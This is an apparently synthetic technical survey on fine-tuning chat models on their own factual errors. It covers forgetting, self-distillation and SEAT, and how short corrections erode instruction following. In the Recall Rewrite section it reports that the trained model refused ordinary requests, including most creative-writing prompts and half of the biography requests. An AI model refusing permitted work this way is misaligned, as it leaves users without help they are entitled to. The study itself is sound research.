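# Fine-tuning chat models on their own factual errors: the cost to instruction following and harmlessness, and the methods that limit it

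## How a chat model's factual errors are turned into training data

A chat model is a language model that first learns from raw text and is then trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Chat models still state falsehoods. One remedy, called "fine-tuning on errors" for short, is to collect questions that a model gets wrong, pair each with a correct answer, and train the model further on those pairs. Developers use the model's wrong answers only to select the questions, not as training data.

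Fine-tuning a chat model on its own factual errors can teach it the missing facts, but it can also make the model ignore parts of requests that it used to follow or comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse. The model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in earlier stages of training, which also produced many of its factual errors.

### From raw text to a chat model

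The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives high probability to each token given the tokens before it. In their survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the quantity to minimise as −Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over the text. After pre-training, the model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

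Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with suitable responses. Safety training, part of what the survey calls model alignment, then moves the model's responses towards human values and preferences. Some developers use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favour responses that receive a higher reward based on human feedback. Others train directly on records of which responses people preferred. The resulting chat model, just before any factual correction, is the initial model, and it is the baseline for every loss described later.

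None of these stages checks the model's statements against the world one by one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, go further and argue that pre-training would lead to false statements even if the text contained no errors. They start from the observation that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any language model can double as a classifier of statements: call a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold, and invalid otherwise. If that classifier makes mistakes, so must the generator, and they prove the bound

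error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is small after ordinary pre-training. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so no classifier can work out a date that it has not seen. The result is a concrete prediction: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version, and they found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once.

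A model could escape the bound by replying "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because of how benchmarks are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. Models also make errors because the world changes after their training text ends.

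If this account is right, a model's errors will disproportionately involve obscure facts. This matters because a model that learns new facts tends to make more false statements about other things.

A developer could instead leave the weights unchanged and use retrieval, which fetches relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) cites evidence that retrieval adds knowledge more effectively than unsupervised fine-tuning. Changing the weights makes the most sense when the model has to answer without a document store, or when a lookup on every query would take too long or cost too much money.

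### Building the error set

In an invented example, a developer asks the initial model, "In what year did the lighthouse at Port Ansel first operate?" The model replies "1874", but the harbour records give 1891.

To find such failures, the developer needs many questions with known answers, either from an existing test set or from users' queries, and a way to grade the model's responses. A program can grade a multiple-choice test by picking out the chosen letter. Free text is harder to grade because someone must decide whether an answer like "it was lit in the early 1890s" counts as correct. A strict grader fills the list of errors with facts the model already had, while a lenient one misses real errors. A model that samples its answers may also get a question right one time and wrong the next if the two candidate answers have similar probabilities, so a single pass over the questions will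 count some facts the model half knows as errors.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, gave the selection step a formal definition. Questions arrive in batches Q_1, Q_2 and so on, and the model that faces batch t is f_{t−1}, the product of all corrections so far. The error set is

E_t = {(x, y) ∈ Q_t : f_{t−1}(x) ≠ y},

where x is a question and y its correct answer. In the first round f_0 is the initial model, and the pair (lighthouse question, 1891) enters E_1 because f_0 answered 1874. The definition ties the set to one model at one moment. Another chat model might know the date, and the same model might miss different questions after a round of training. Lin and colleagues keep only the failures for a practical reason: labelling every query that reaches a deployed system would cost too much, whereas users report mistakes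 of their own accord.

The next step is to write the correction, a target response such as "The lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891." A developer can also write several questions about the same fact, train the model on some of them, and hold one back for testing. Shi and colleagues did this in the *InstructReplay* experiments, with 9,600 training questions covering 3,561 groups of facts in each of two subject areas.

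### The loss that teaches the correction

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target response, token by token. For a set D of questions x and corrections y, the developer minimises

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ_{(x,y)∈D} (1/|y|) Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Here θ denotes the weights, |y| the number of tokens in the correction, and p_θ the model's probability. The loss includes only the correction's tokens, with the question as context.

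Suppose, for simplicity, that a year is one token, and that after "first operated in" the model gives the target, 1891, a probability of 0.05 and 1874 a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. Its gradient with respect to each token's score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target, which gives −0.95 for 1891 and +0.6 for 1874. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of 1891 and lowers that of 1874. Once 1891 reaches a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The probability of 1874 falls because the probabilities must sum to one, not because the loss formula singles it out as wrong.

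L(θ) has no term for any other prompt either. The same weights produce the model's poems and refusals, and standard fine-tuning, which uses this loss on the corrections alone, does not penalize changes to those outputs.

Lin and colleagues measured how fine-tuning a model on its errors affects its existing skill. They trained BART-base, a small text-to-text model, to answer questions from the SQuAD dataset, then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions that gradually shifted towards other datasets. After each batch, they fine-tuned it on the questions it had got wrong, and it then answered about 97% of them correctly on average. By the end, its accuracy on the original SQuAD-type questions had fallen from 80.3% to 66.2%. The corrections also carried over to new questions, raising accuracy on held-out questions from the newer datasets from 31.3% to 48.9%. Mixing stored earlier examples into every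 update kept accuracy on the original data at 78.1% and fixed nearly as many errors.

This is limited evidence about chat models for two reasons. BART-base did not follow instructions or refuse requests, so it had neither behavior to lose. Each question also came with a passage containing the answer, so the errors were failures of reading more than gaps in stored knowledge. Later work on refinement, such as *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), also collects mispredicted examples, and tries to predict which previously correct answers a given fix will make wrong, so that a developer could anticipate some of the damage.

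### CEM: from mistakes to study material

A correction can be longer than a one-line answer. In *CEM* (short for "Continue Evolving from Mistakes"), Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024) treat each wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks some background knowledge, and search for text that supplies it.

The pipeline tests a chat model on a set of multiple-choice questions and keeps the ones the model misses. A second, small language model lists the pieces of knowledge that each missed question depends on. In the lighthouse example, these might be "Port Ansel" and "harbour lights". The pipeline searches Bing or Wikipedia for these terms and discards any result that contains both the original question and its answer, so that the chat model cannot memorise the test. A larger model checked samples of the collected text and rated about two thirds of the passages useful for answering the missed questions.

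In the main experiment, the training mix contained 25,000 Wikipedia passages and up to four kinds of instruction data, with 2,000 examples of each kind. One kind showed the multiple-choice format, and another asked the model to extract an answer from a supplied passage. Review examples repeated questions the model had answered correctly in the previous round, and general conversations were included to preserve its other abilities. After fine-tuning, the developer tests the model again, collects a new set of mistakes and can start another round.

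Fine-tuning on mistakes from Xiezhi, a Chinese test, raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on that test from 25.1% to 54.7% and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's from 42.4% to 56.9%. Scores also rose on CMMLU, a test that wasn't used to collect mistakes. But Llama started at 23.0% on CMMLU, about what guessing gives with four options, so some of its improvement may come from learning how to take such tests.

Zhao and colleagues also counted separately the answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which a single accuracy figure would not show. Adding review examples cut the share of Llama's answers that went from right to wrong by 5.6 points, compared with training without the extraction and review examples. They checked for wider forgetting with one test of multi-step question answering and one of school mathematics. CEM shows that a model's mistakes can guide the choice of training data,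 but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still followed instructions or refused harmful requests.

### Measuring what changed

An evaluation has to test whether the model learned the facts, still follows instructions, and still refuses requests it should refuse.

Acquisition is the gain in correct answers to reworded questions about the taught facts. A model could answer the training question by repeating a memorised string, so the developer asks instead, "When was the Port Ansel light first lit?" In *InstructReplay*, Shi and colleagues put 512 such questions to each model and had three judge models compare every answer with a card listing the essential facts and their source. An answer passed if at least two judges found all the essential facts in it. Acquisition is 100 × (C − C₀)/512, where C is the number of answers that passed after training and C₀ is the number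 that passed before.

The figure is a net gain. In one run, 59 answers became correct and 30 stopped being correct, for a gain of 5.7 points. The figure also depends on judges that nobody had calibrated against human graders, and on test questions that don't reveal the answer. One question named the technique behind a graphics system's speed, which was half of the fact being tested. A model that restates a fact correctly may also still be unable to use it, for instance to say how old the lighthouse was in 1900.

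The questions in this study did not come from each model's own errors. The three initial models already answered between 11% and 19% of the biomedical test questions correctly, so the study closely approximates training on an error set.

The standard test of instruction following is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check. A prompt might ask for a letter written entirely in lowercase, or for exactly three bullet points. The instruction-level score is the share of instructions obeyed, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which the model obeyed every instruction. A response that meets two of a prompt's three demands earns two thirds on the instruction-level score and nothing on the prompt-level score. Strict scoring checks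 the response as written. Loose scoring also accepts a response that passes once formatting marks, the first line or the last line are removed. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that really did break a word limit.

IFEval can detect severe damage to instruction following (one model's score in *InstructReplay* fell from 71% to 9% after standard fine-tuning), but it checks only the form of a response, not its truth or quality. For example, a letter written in lowercase as instructed passes even if it wrongly dates the lighthouse to 1874. IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction are also a narrow sample. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it alongside IFBench, a harder test with 58 kinds of constraint, and FollowBench, which uses a strong language model as a judge because code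 cannot check every request.

Judged chat quality, in which people or a judge model rate or compare whole responses, covers more of what users care about. Zhou and colleagues note that human ratings are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a judge model's ratings are only as good as the judge.

Researchers often combine several such tests into one measure of forgetting. Shi and colleagues average the declines on five benchmarks, none of which tests safety, and count any improvement as zero so that a gain in mathematics cannot offset a loss in instruction following.

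*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can degrade safety even when the training data are benign, so harmlessness needs its own test. The basic measure is the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts, such as a request for a way to sabotage the Port Ansel lamp so that ships run aground. Because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, the test also needs a control. This is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How did keepers kill the flame at dawn?" A developer who sees refusals of harmful prompts rise after fine-tuning should check this control before calling the model safer.

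Refusal rates depend on which prompts are used, and a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. Refusal rates also don't capture harmful content in replies to innocent questions. They are especially hard to interpret after training on short factual answers, because a model may respond to a dangerous request with one vague sentence that isn't a refusal but gives the asker almost nothing to use. The grader therefore has to score how harmful the content is as well as whether the model refused.

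## What learning missed facts does to the rest of the model's knowledge

A set of a model's own factual errors contains both facts the model never stored and facts it partly knows but failed to produce under one particular wording. Fine-tuning the model on the facts it never stored can damage its existing knowledge.

### Missing facts and facts the model fails to state

Collecting wrong answers leaves out every fact the model states reliably, so an error set contains a larger share of missing facts than the questions it came from. To measure this share, a developer needs a test that separates the two kinds of error. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, built one called SLiCK. It puts each question to the model behind ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of similar questions. For each prompt it collects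 one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at random. The 170 answers place the fact in one of four categories:

| Category | What the model does | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right under all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but some sampled answer is | 17% |
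| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model without chat training, on questions built from Wikidata. If the model answered each question once with greedy decoding, it would get all the Unknown and WeaklyKnown questions wrong, along with some of the MaybeKnown ones. Unknown questions would make up 47% to 68% of these errors, depending on how many MaybeKnown questions the model missed.

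The Unknown label was fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Still, 170 failed attempts don't prove that the weights contain no trace of a fact. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites concurrent work by Calderon and colleagues which finds that recall, rather than storage, is the main limit on factual accuracy, so some Unknown facts may be stored but not recalled. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, more than 15 million model calls for the full dataset, but Gekhman and colleagues found that using fewer than ten prompts mislabeled more facts as Unknown when the model could answer them.

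### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

To test how training on Unknown facts affects a model, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all while keeping the training set the same size. They trained for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The test questions covered different facts from the training set, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

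The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest and lowered its test accuracy. With an even mix of known and Unknown examples, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% at the end. With only Unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. An error set made up mostly of obscure facts is close to the Unknown-only case.

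A simple linear formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, though the coefficient on U there was only −3.0. Learning where obscure places are could thus make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

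Stopping training at the peak avoids most of the damage, but the model hasn't yet learned the new facts, so this is little use to a developer who wants to teach them. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 59% of test questions at the peak and 56% at the end of training, but its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8%. This prevented the decline, but the model learned to say "I don't know" instead of learning the missing facts.

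### How new facts interfere with old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns a habit of answering when it doesn't know the answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that most of the damage comes from interference, in which new facts overwrite parts of old facts that the model represents similarly.

Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model, was trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested on other HighlyKnown facts. Its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown ones. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell more, from about 64% to 43%. When the Unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy on the held-out HighlyKnown facts stayed near 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

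If learning new facts damages the model's other knowledge by teaching it to guess, the damage should not depend on what the new facts are about. If the model is running out of storage, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subjects. If the new facts interfere with existing ones, the damage should fall mainly on facts whose subjects resemble those of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented places. Some had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired both kinds with real countries and used the same question for both, so only the name differed. The model learned all the new facts in either case, but its score on held-out facts fell by up to 39 points after it learned a million name-like places, compared with at most 4 points after a million codes.

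They then replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with code, so that it looked less like a real name. After 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the name-like places. The larger the loss for a kind of name, the more similar the untrained model's internal vectors for it were to its vectors for real cities. Replacing the country names with invented names or codes made little difference.

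To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, the vector that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W that sums u_{f(x)} k_xᵀ over all stored subjects, where f(x) is the stored answer. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W k_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the memory by

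ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_jᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. For an old subject h, the score of answer y therefore changes by

η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · k_jᵀk_h.

The last factor is how much the two keys overlap. The keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. The key for a random code overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the model that the code is in Greece barely changes its answer for Milan.

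When the new answers are spread over many countries, the pushes partly cancel. The total disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts at the same overlap produce about ten times the disturbance. The model forgets Milan's country once the disturbance exceeds the margin by which "Italy" led the next-highest-scoring answer. A small margin would also explain why MaybeKnown facts are harmed most. This account greatly simplifies a real network, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts which conditions do more harm, not how much harm they do.

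Measurements inside the model fit the explanation that similar place names interfere with each other. The vectors for held-out places shifted by about 11% while the model learned name-like places, compared with 5% while it learned codes. But the experiment doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the model learned a habit of guessing. A model can easily tell a code from a name, so it might learn to guess about codes without changing how it answers questions about Milan. Interference between similar names also doesn't obviously explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm on unrelated kinds of question.

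### Self-distillation and attention-only training

If learning new facts disturbs the outputs for old ones, one remedy is to penalise changes in the outputs. Self-distillation does this with a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and froze that version as the teacher. They then trained on known and Unknown facts together with the loss

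L = L_task + λτ² · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_model),

where L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities lie from the teacher's, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the temperature τ makes both distributions sharper or flatter before the comparison.

The penalty need not stop the model from learning facts the teacher lacks, as the lighthouse question shows. Suppose the teacher gives 1891 a probability of 0.05 and 1874 a probability of 0.6, as before. With λ and τ both set to 1, the loss at that token is lowest halfway between the correction and the teacher's distribution, at 0.525 for 1891 and 0.3 for 1874. Greedy decoding now gives the right answer, and the other candidates keep their old probabilities relative to one another. In this simplified case, though, sampling would still produce 1874 about three times in ten.

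In the experiment, which used a temperature of 0.5, held-out accuracy was 91% after self-distillation and 78% after standard fine-tuning. The model learned slightly fewer of the new facts with self-distillation (93.4%, compared with 94.6%). Several methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs reached only 80% to 83% on held-out facts at their best settings. In a related test on invented places, the self-distillation penalty worked as well on the teacher's 76 most probable tokens as on the whole vocabulary, but gave no protection when applied to 76 random tokens. The penalty apparently works by preserving the order of the plausible answers.

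The other remedy trains only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Held-out accuracy stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. The method therefore suits teaching a format or style but not correcting errors. On the two larger models, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention matrix to prevent it.

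They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Qwen 2.5-1.5B produced these results:

| Training | Final held-out factual accuracy | Change from shared peak (points) | Change from own start (points) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | – | – | 38.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 | 50.5% |
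| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 | 47.2% |

The 7.4-point fall is measured from the standard run's own peak of 86.9%, reached after its third epoch. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, standard fine-tuning lost only 2.6 points, or six of the 229 test questions, and both remedies raised the score.

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model preferred the model's response to a reference response, here on 200 instructions. Every method improved on the untrained model. Self-distillation's lead over standard fine-tuning is too small to be meaningful, because the untrained model's own score varied from 37.8% to 39.8% across repeated runs. Attention-only training scored lowest of the three at the epoch chosen for comparison, though it had reached 50.3% two epochs earlier. Because the model began without chat training, these scores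 show that it could learn to follow instructions under the remedies, but not whether a chat model would keep that ability while learning corrections.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. *Don’t Make It Up*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls the ability to express uncertainty in such cases "ignorance awareness". In the longer version, *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on one of two sets of invented facts or on news from the first half of 2025, which neither model had seen. They then asked questions that the models had no way to answer, and people judged whether each response admitted this.

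None did after standard fine-tuning, for either model on any of the three datasets. In one example, Llama was asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's). It originally replied that it was not aware of such an announcement, but after training on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

Before training, the models' activations (the internal values they compute for an input) formed separate clusters for familiar and unfamiliar questions, but these clusters merged after training. Shen and colleagues also prove that the tendency to admit ignorance can change by at most a constant multiple of the distance the activations move. A large loss of this tendency therefore requires a large movement, but such a movement can also occur without a loss, so the proof supports their explanation without establishing it.

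The SEAT method freezes a random 80% of the weights and adds a KL penalty on copies of the training questions in which an invented subject replaces the real one. For example, while the model learns that the lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891, the penalty keeps its response to the same question about a made-up "Port Merrow" close to the initial model's response. With SEAT, the models' responses acknowledged ignorance in 95% to 100% of cases. On Llama, with one set of invented facts, the rate was 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the penalty alone. The SEAT-trained models also answered 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly, so they had not begun to refuse everything.

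SEAT's scores for learning the new facts were nearly perfect too, but they measured word overlap on the training questions, not on reworded ones. The method also depends on how the initial model responds when it doesn't know an answer. If that model confidently guessed 1874 for Port Ansel, it may guess a date for Port Merrow as well, and the penalty would preserve the guess. When building an error set, a developer should therefore record which errors were wrong guesses and which were admissions of ignorance. If both are simply counted as errors, training discourages the model from admitting ignorance as well as from giving false answers.

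### Fitting the targets to what the model knows

Two proposals from 2026 change the training targets or how strongly the model is trained on them. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the original responses but weakens the training signal on doubtful facts. An annotation step marks the tokens that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits its score. For each marked token, training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), weighted by the risk score, where p is the probability of the target token. The penalty counteracts the ordinary loss, which raises p, so the model learns doubtful facts with less confidence. It applies only if the target is already the model's most probable token and would remain so after the intended reduction in p.

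PRISM raised the average factual score on all three models tested, by 0.5 to 2.7 points over standard fine-tuning. However, the factual tests supplied reference documents, so they measured how well the models used evidence more than what they remembered. IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, rose from 60.8% to 63.4% on Qwen3-4B and from 45.7% to 61.9% on Qwen3-8B, but fell from 45.8% to 43.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. These results look fragile, because making the penalty either ten times weaker or five times stronger on Qwen3-4B lowered IFEval to between 52% and 53%, well below standard fine-tuning. A version that masked facts but dropped the adjustment based on the model's own probabilities scored slightly below standard fine-tuning on the factual tests.

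Becker and colleagues rewrite the responses instead. In their Evidence Rewrite method, the model drafts an answer before it is fine-tuned. A second model splits the draft into separate claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and writes the training response from the supported ones. The check matters, since FLAME, an earlier method that trains on such drafts without checking them, did no better than standard fine-tuning in their comparison.

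Recall Rewrite tests whether the model already holds each claim in the original training response. A second model writes five questions about the claim, and the model being tested answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The second model removes claims that fail this test, or replaces the whole response with a refusal if too little remains.

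Qwen3-4B wrote more accurate biographies after training on 3,468 rewritten conversations. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% under standard fine-tuning to 56% with Recall Rewrite and 42% with Evidence Rewrite. But the Recall Rewrite model became more accurate largely by making fewer claims. It refused to write biographies of 252 of the 500 people, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Its IFEval score fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because it refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. It did as well as before on the remaining prompts.

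To isolate the effect of unknown claims, Becker and colleagues varied the share of factual claims in the training responses that were unknown, while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Biography accuracy was 52% when all the claims were known, and 39% when either half or all of them were unknown. This differs from the steady decline Gekhman and colleagues found, and suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, although the test covered a single model and dataset.

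### When the missing fact is the one to teach

Applying Recall Rewrite to the corrections themselves would defeat the purpose of an error set. If the model can't recall the year in the lighthouse correction, the method deletes it, which leaves nothing useful, so the new target is a refusal. Training on that refusal might stop the model from saying 1874, but it wouldn't teach the model 1891. Becker and colleagues state that they don't aim to add knowledge, and they consider retrieval or further pre-training better suited to that.

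The recall test used by Gekhman and colleagues could still help a developer sort the errors. In their experiments, training on MaybeKnown facts alone gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts. WeaklyKnown facts are riskier, since training on them to the end reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95% to 74%. For Unknown facts, the developer must choose between teaching the model to admit ignorance, relying on retrieval for the answer, and teaching the fact while trying to protect the model's other knowledge. Self-distillation has the best results for teaching facts this way, but Kaplan and colleagues tested it on one-line questions about places and artworks, not on a chat model's own errors.

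Filtering can also remove unneeded facts from a correction. If the target for the lighthouse question gives the year, the first keeper's name, and the tower's height, the model has to learn three new facts to fix one mistake, so a developer can keep the year and cut the rest. Rewriting the correction in the model's own words may make its style more familiar, but the year is still just as new to the model.

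## Why short factual answers weaken instruction following

Cutting a correction down to the one fact the model missed avoids training the model on extra facts, but it makes the training answer very short. After training on thousands of such answers, a chat model tends to give short, direct replies to everything, including requests for a letter, a worked solution or a piece of code.

### How brevity spreads to other prompts

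Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model where a response ends as well as what it contains. The correction "The lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891." is followed by a special token that ends the model's turn. Suppose the initial model, which might have gone on to describe the harbour, gives this end token a probability of 0.1. The gradient with respect to the token's score is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, almost as large as the −0.95 for the year 1891. The training step therefore teaches the model to stop after one sentence about as strongly as it teaches the date.

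The loss also averages over the tokens of each correction, so the end token counts for more in a short answer. Shi and colleagues found in *InstructReplay* that the training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the initial models' own answers to general instructions averaged about 340. At those lengths, the end token has about 1/30 of the weight in a training answer and about 1/340 in an answer to a general instruction.

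A correction that gives the date for one lighthouse also teaches the model to stop early, as does every other short correction. In the associative-memory model of Kaplan and colleagues, updates towards many different answers partly cancel. The update towards stopping has the same direction in every example, so by the same reasoning it should accumulate. It can also affect unrelated prompts, because a chat model reads every request inside the same template, with the same marker before its reply. A request for a letter therefore shares part of its context with every correction.

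Experiments on writing style support the idea that such habits form quickly. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, trained GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on abstracts of biomedical papers. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only the topic, only the style or only the facts changed, and compared the model's average log-probability for the two versions:

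log [p(style A) / p(style B)] ≈ mean log p(x_A) − mean log p(x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the same text in two styles. Most of what the models gained on biomedical text, and most of what they lost on ordinary web text, came from shifts in topic and style. Facts accounted for a small part. The shift in style was strongest in roughly the first ten tokens of a text, and between 1,000 and 10,000 documents were enough to produce it. The models also learned it almost fully when Zhang and Wu trained less than 0.1% of the weights, whereas learning facts took far more capacity.

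These were not chat models, and the style was academic prose rather than brevity. Still, 9,600 corrections is within the range that was enough to produce the effect, and the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether it will be a letter or a single sentence. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) had already described a similar effect, "format specialization", and also found that it tends to start at the beginning of fine-tuning.

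### What one pass of fine-tuning did to three chat models

Shi and colleagues measured the damage on SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct, which have three to four billion parameters each. They trained one copy of each model on engineering facts and another on biomedical facts, with one pass through the 9,600 training questions in each of the six runs. The questions were not drawn from each model's own errors, although the models answered few of the test questions correctly before training. Standard fine-tuning taught the facts, raising accuracy on reworded questions by 15 points on average. Scores on the general benchmarks changed as follows.

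| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean change (points) | Range over six runs | Median words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 → 20 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 → 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 27 kinds of reasoning task | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 → 23 |
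| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | no written response |

The benchmark subsets were small, from 64 programming problems to 285 MMLU questions, so the smallest fall on HumanEval+ amounts to four problems. The average losses are far too large to attribute to small subsets, but they varied widely between models. Qwen3 lost only 5 or 6 points in mathematics, while the other two models lost between 35 and 45. The cause is unclear.

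One IFEval task is to write a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. After training on biomedical facts, it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The reply is on topic, but it isn't a letter, and the capital "P" breaks the lowercase rule.

The IFEval results by kind of instruction show that little of the loss comes from replies falling short of a minimum length, even though many prompts set one.

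| Kind of instruction | Instructions per model | Obeyed before | Obeyed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 32 | 59% | 48% |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 36 | 90% | 35% |
| Required opening or closing phrase | 13 | 90% | 13% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 12 | 100% | 24% |
| Combinations, such as repeating the prompt first | 16 | 73% | 10% |
| Response language | 5 | 100% | 33% |
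| Keywords | 44 | 82% | 51% |
| Letter case | 23 | 84% | 64% |
| Punctuation | 14 | 90% | 81% |

Some of these failures follow from brevity, since several titled sections can't fit into 20 words. But the models also left out required closing phrases and failed to write in lowercase when told to more often than before, though a closing phrase takes only a few words and lowercase adds none. This may be partly because the training questions asked only for facts and set no conditions on the form of the answer, so a model could lower its loss without learning to follow such conditions.

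On BIG-Bench Hard, the models often stopped giving answers in a form the grading program could read, and the share of unreadable answers rose from 6% to 45%. Over the six runs, the number of correct answers fell by 583 out of 1,620 and the number of unreadable ones rose by 625, while the number of readable wrong answers fell slightly. Some of the unreadable answers may have been wrong anyway. Among the readable answers, the share that were correct fell from 76% to 64%, so a more lenient grader would probably still have found a loss, though a smaller one.

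### How much of the loss comes from length

Shi and colleagues compared 60 fine-tuned models from ten training methods applied in the six settings. They ranked the models by how much of their original response length they kept and by how much accuracy they kept. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 for IFEval, 0.81 for MATH-500 and 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

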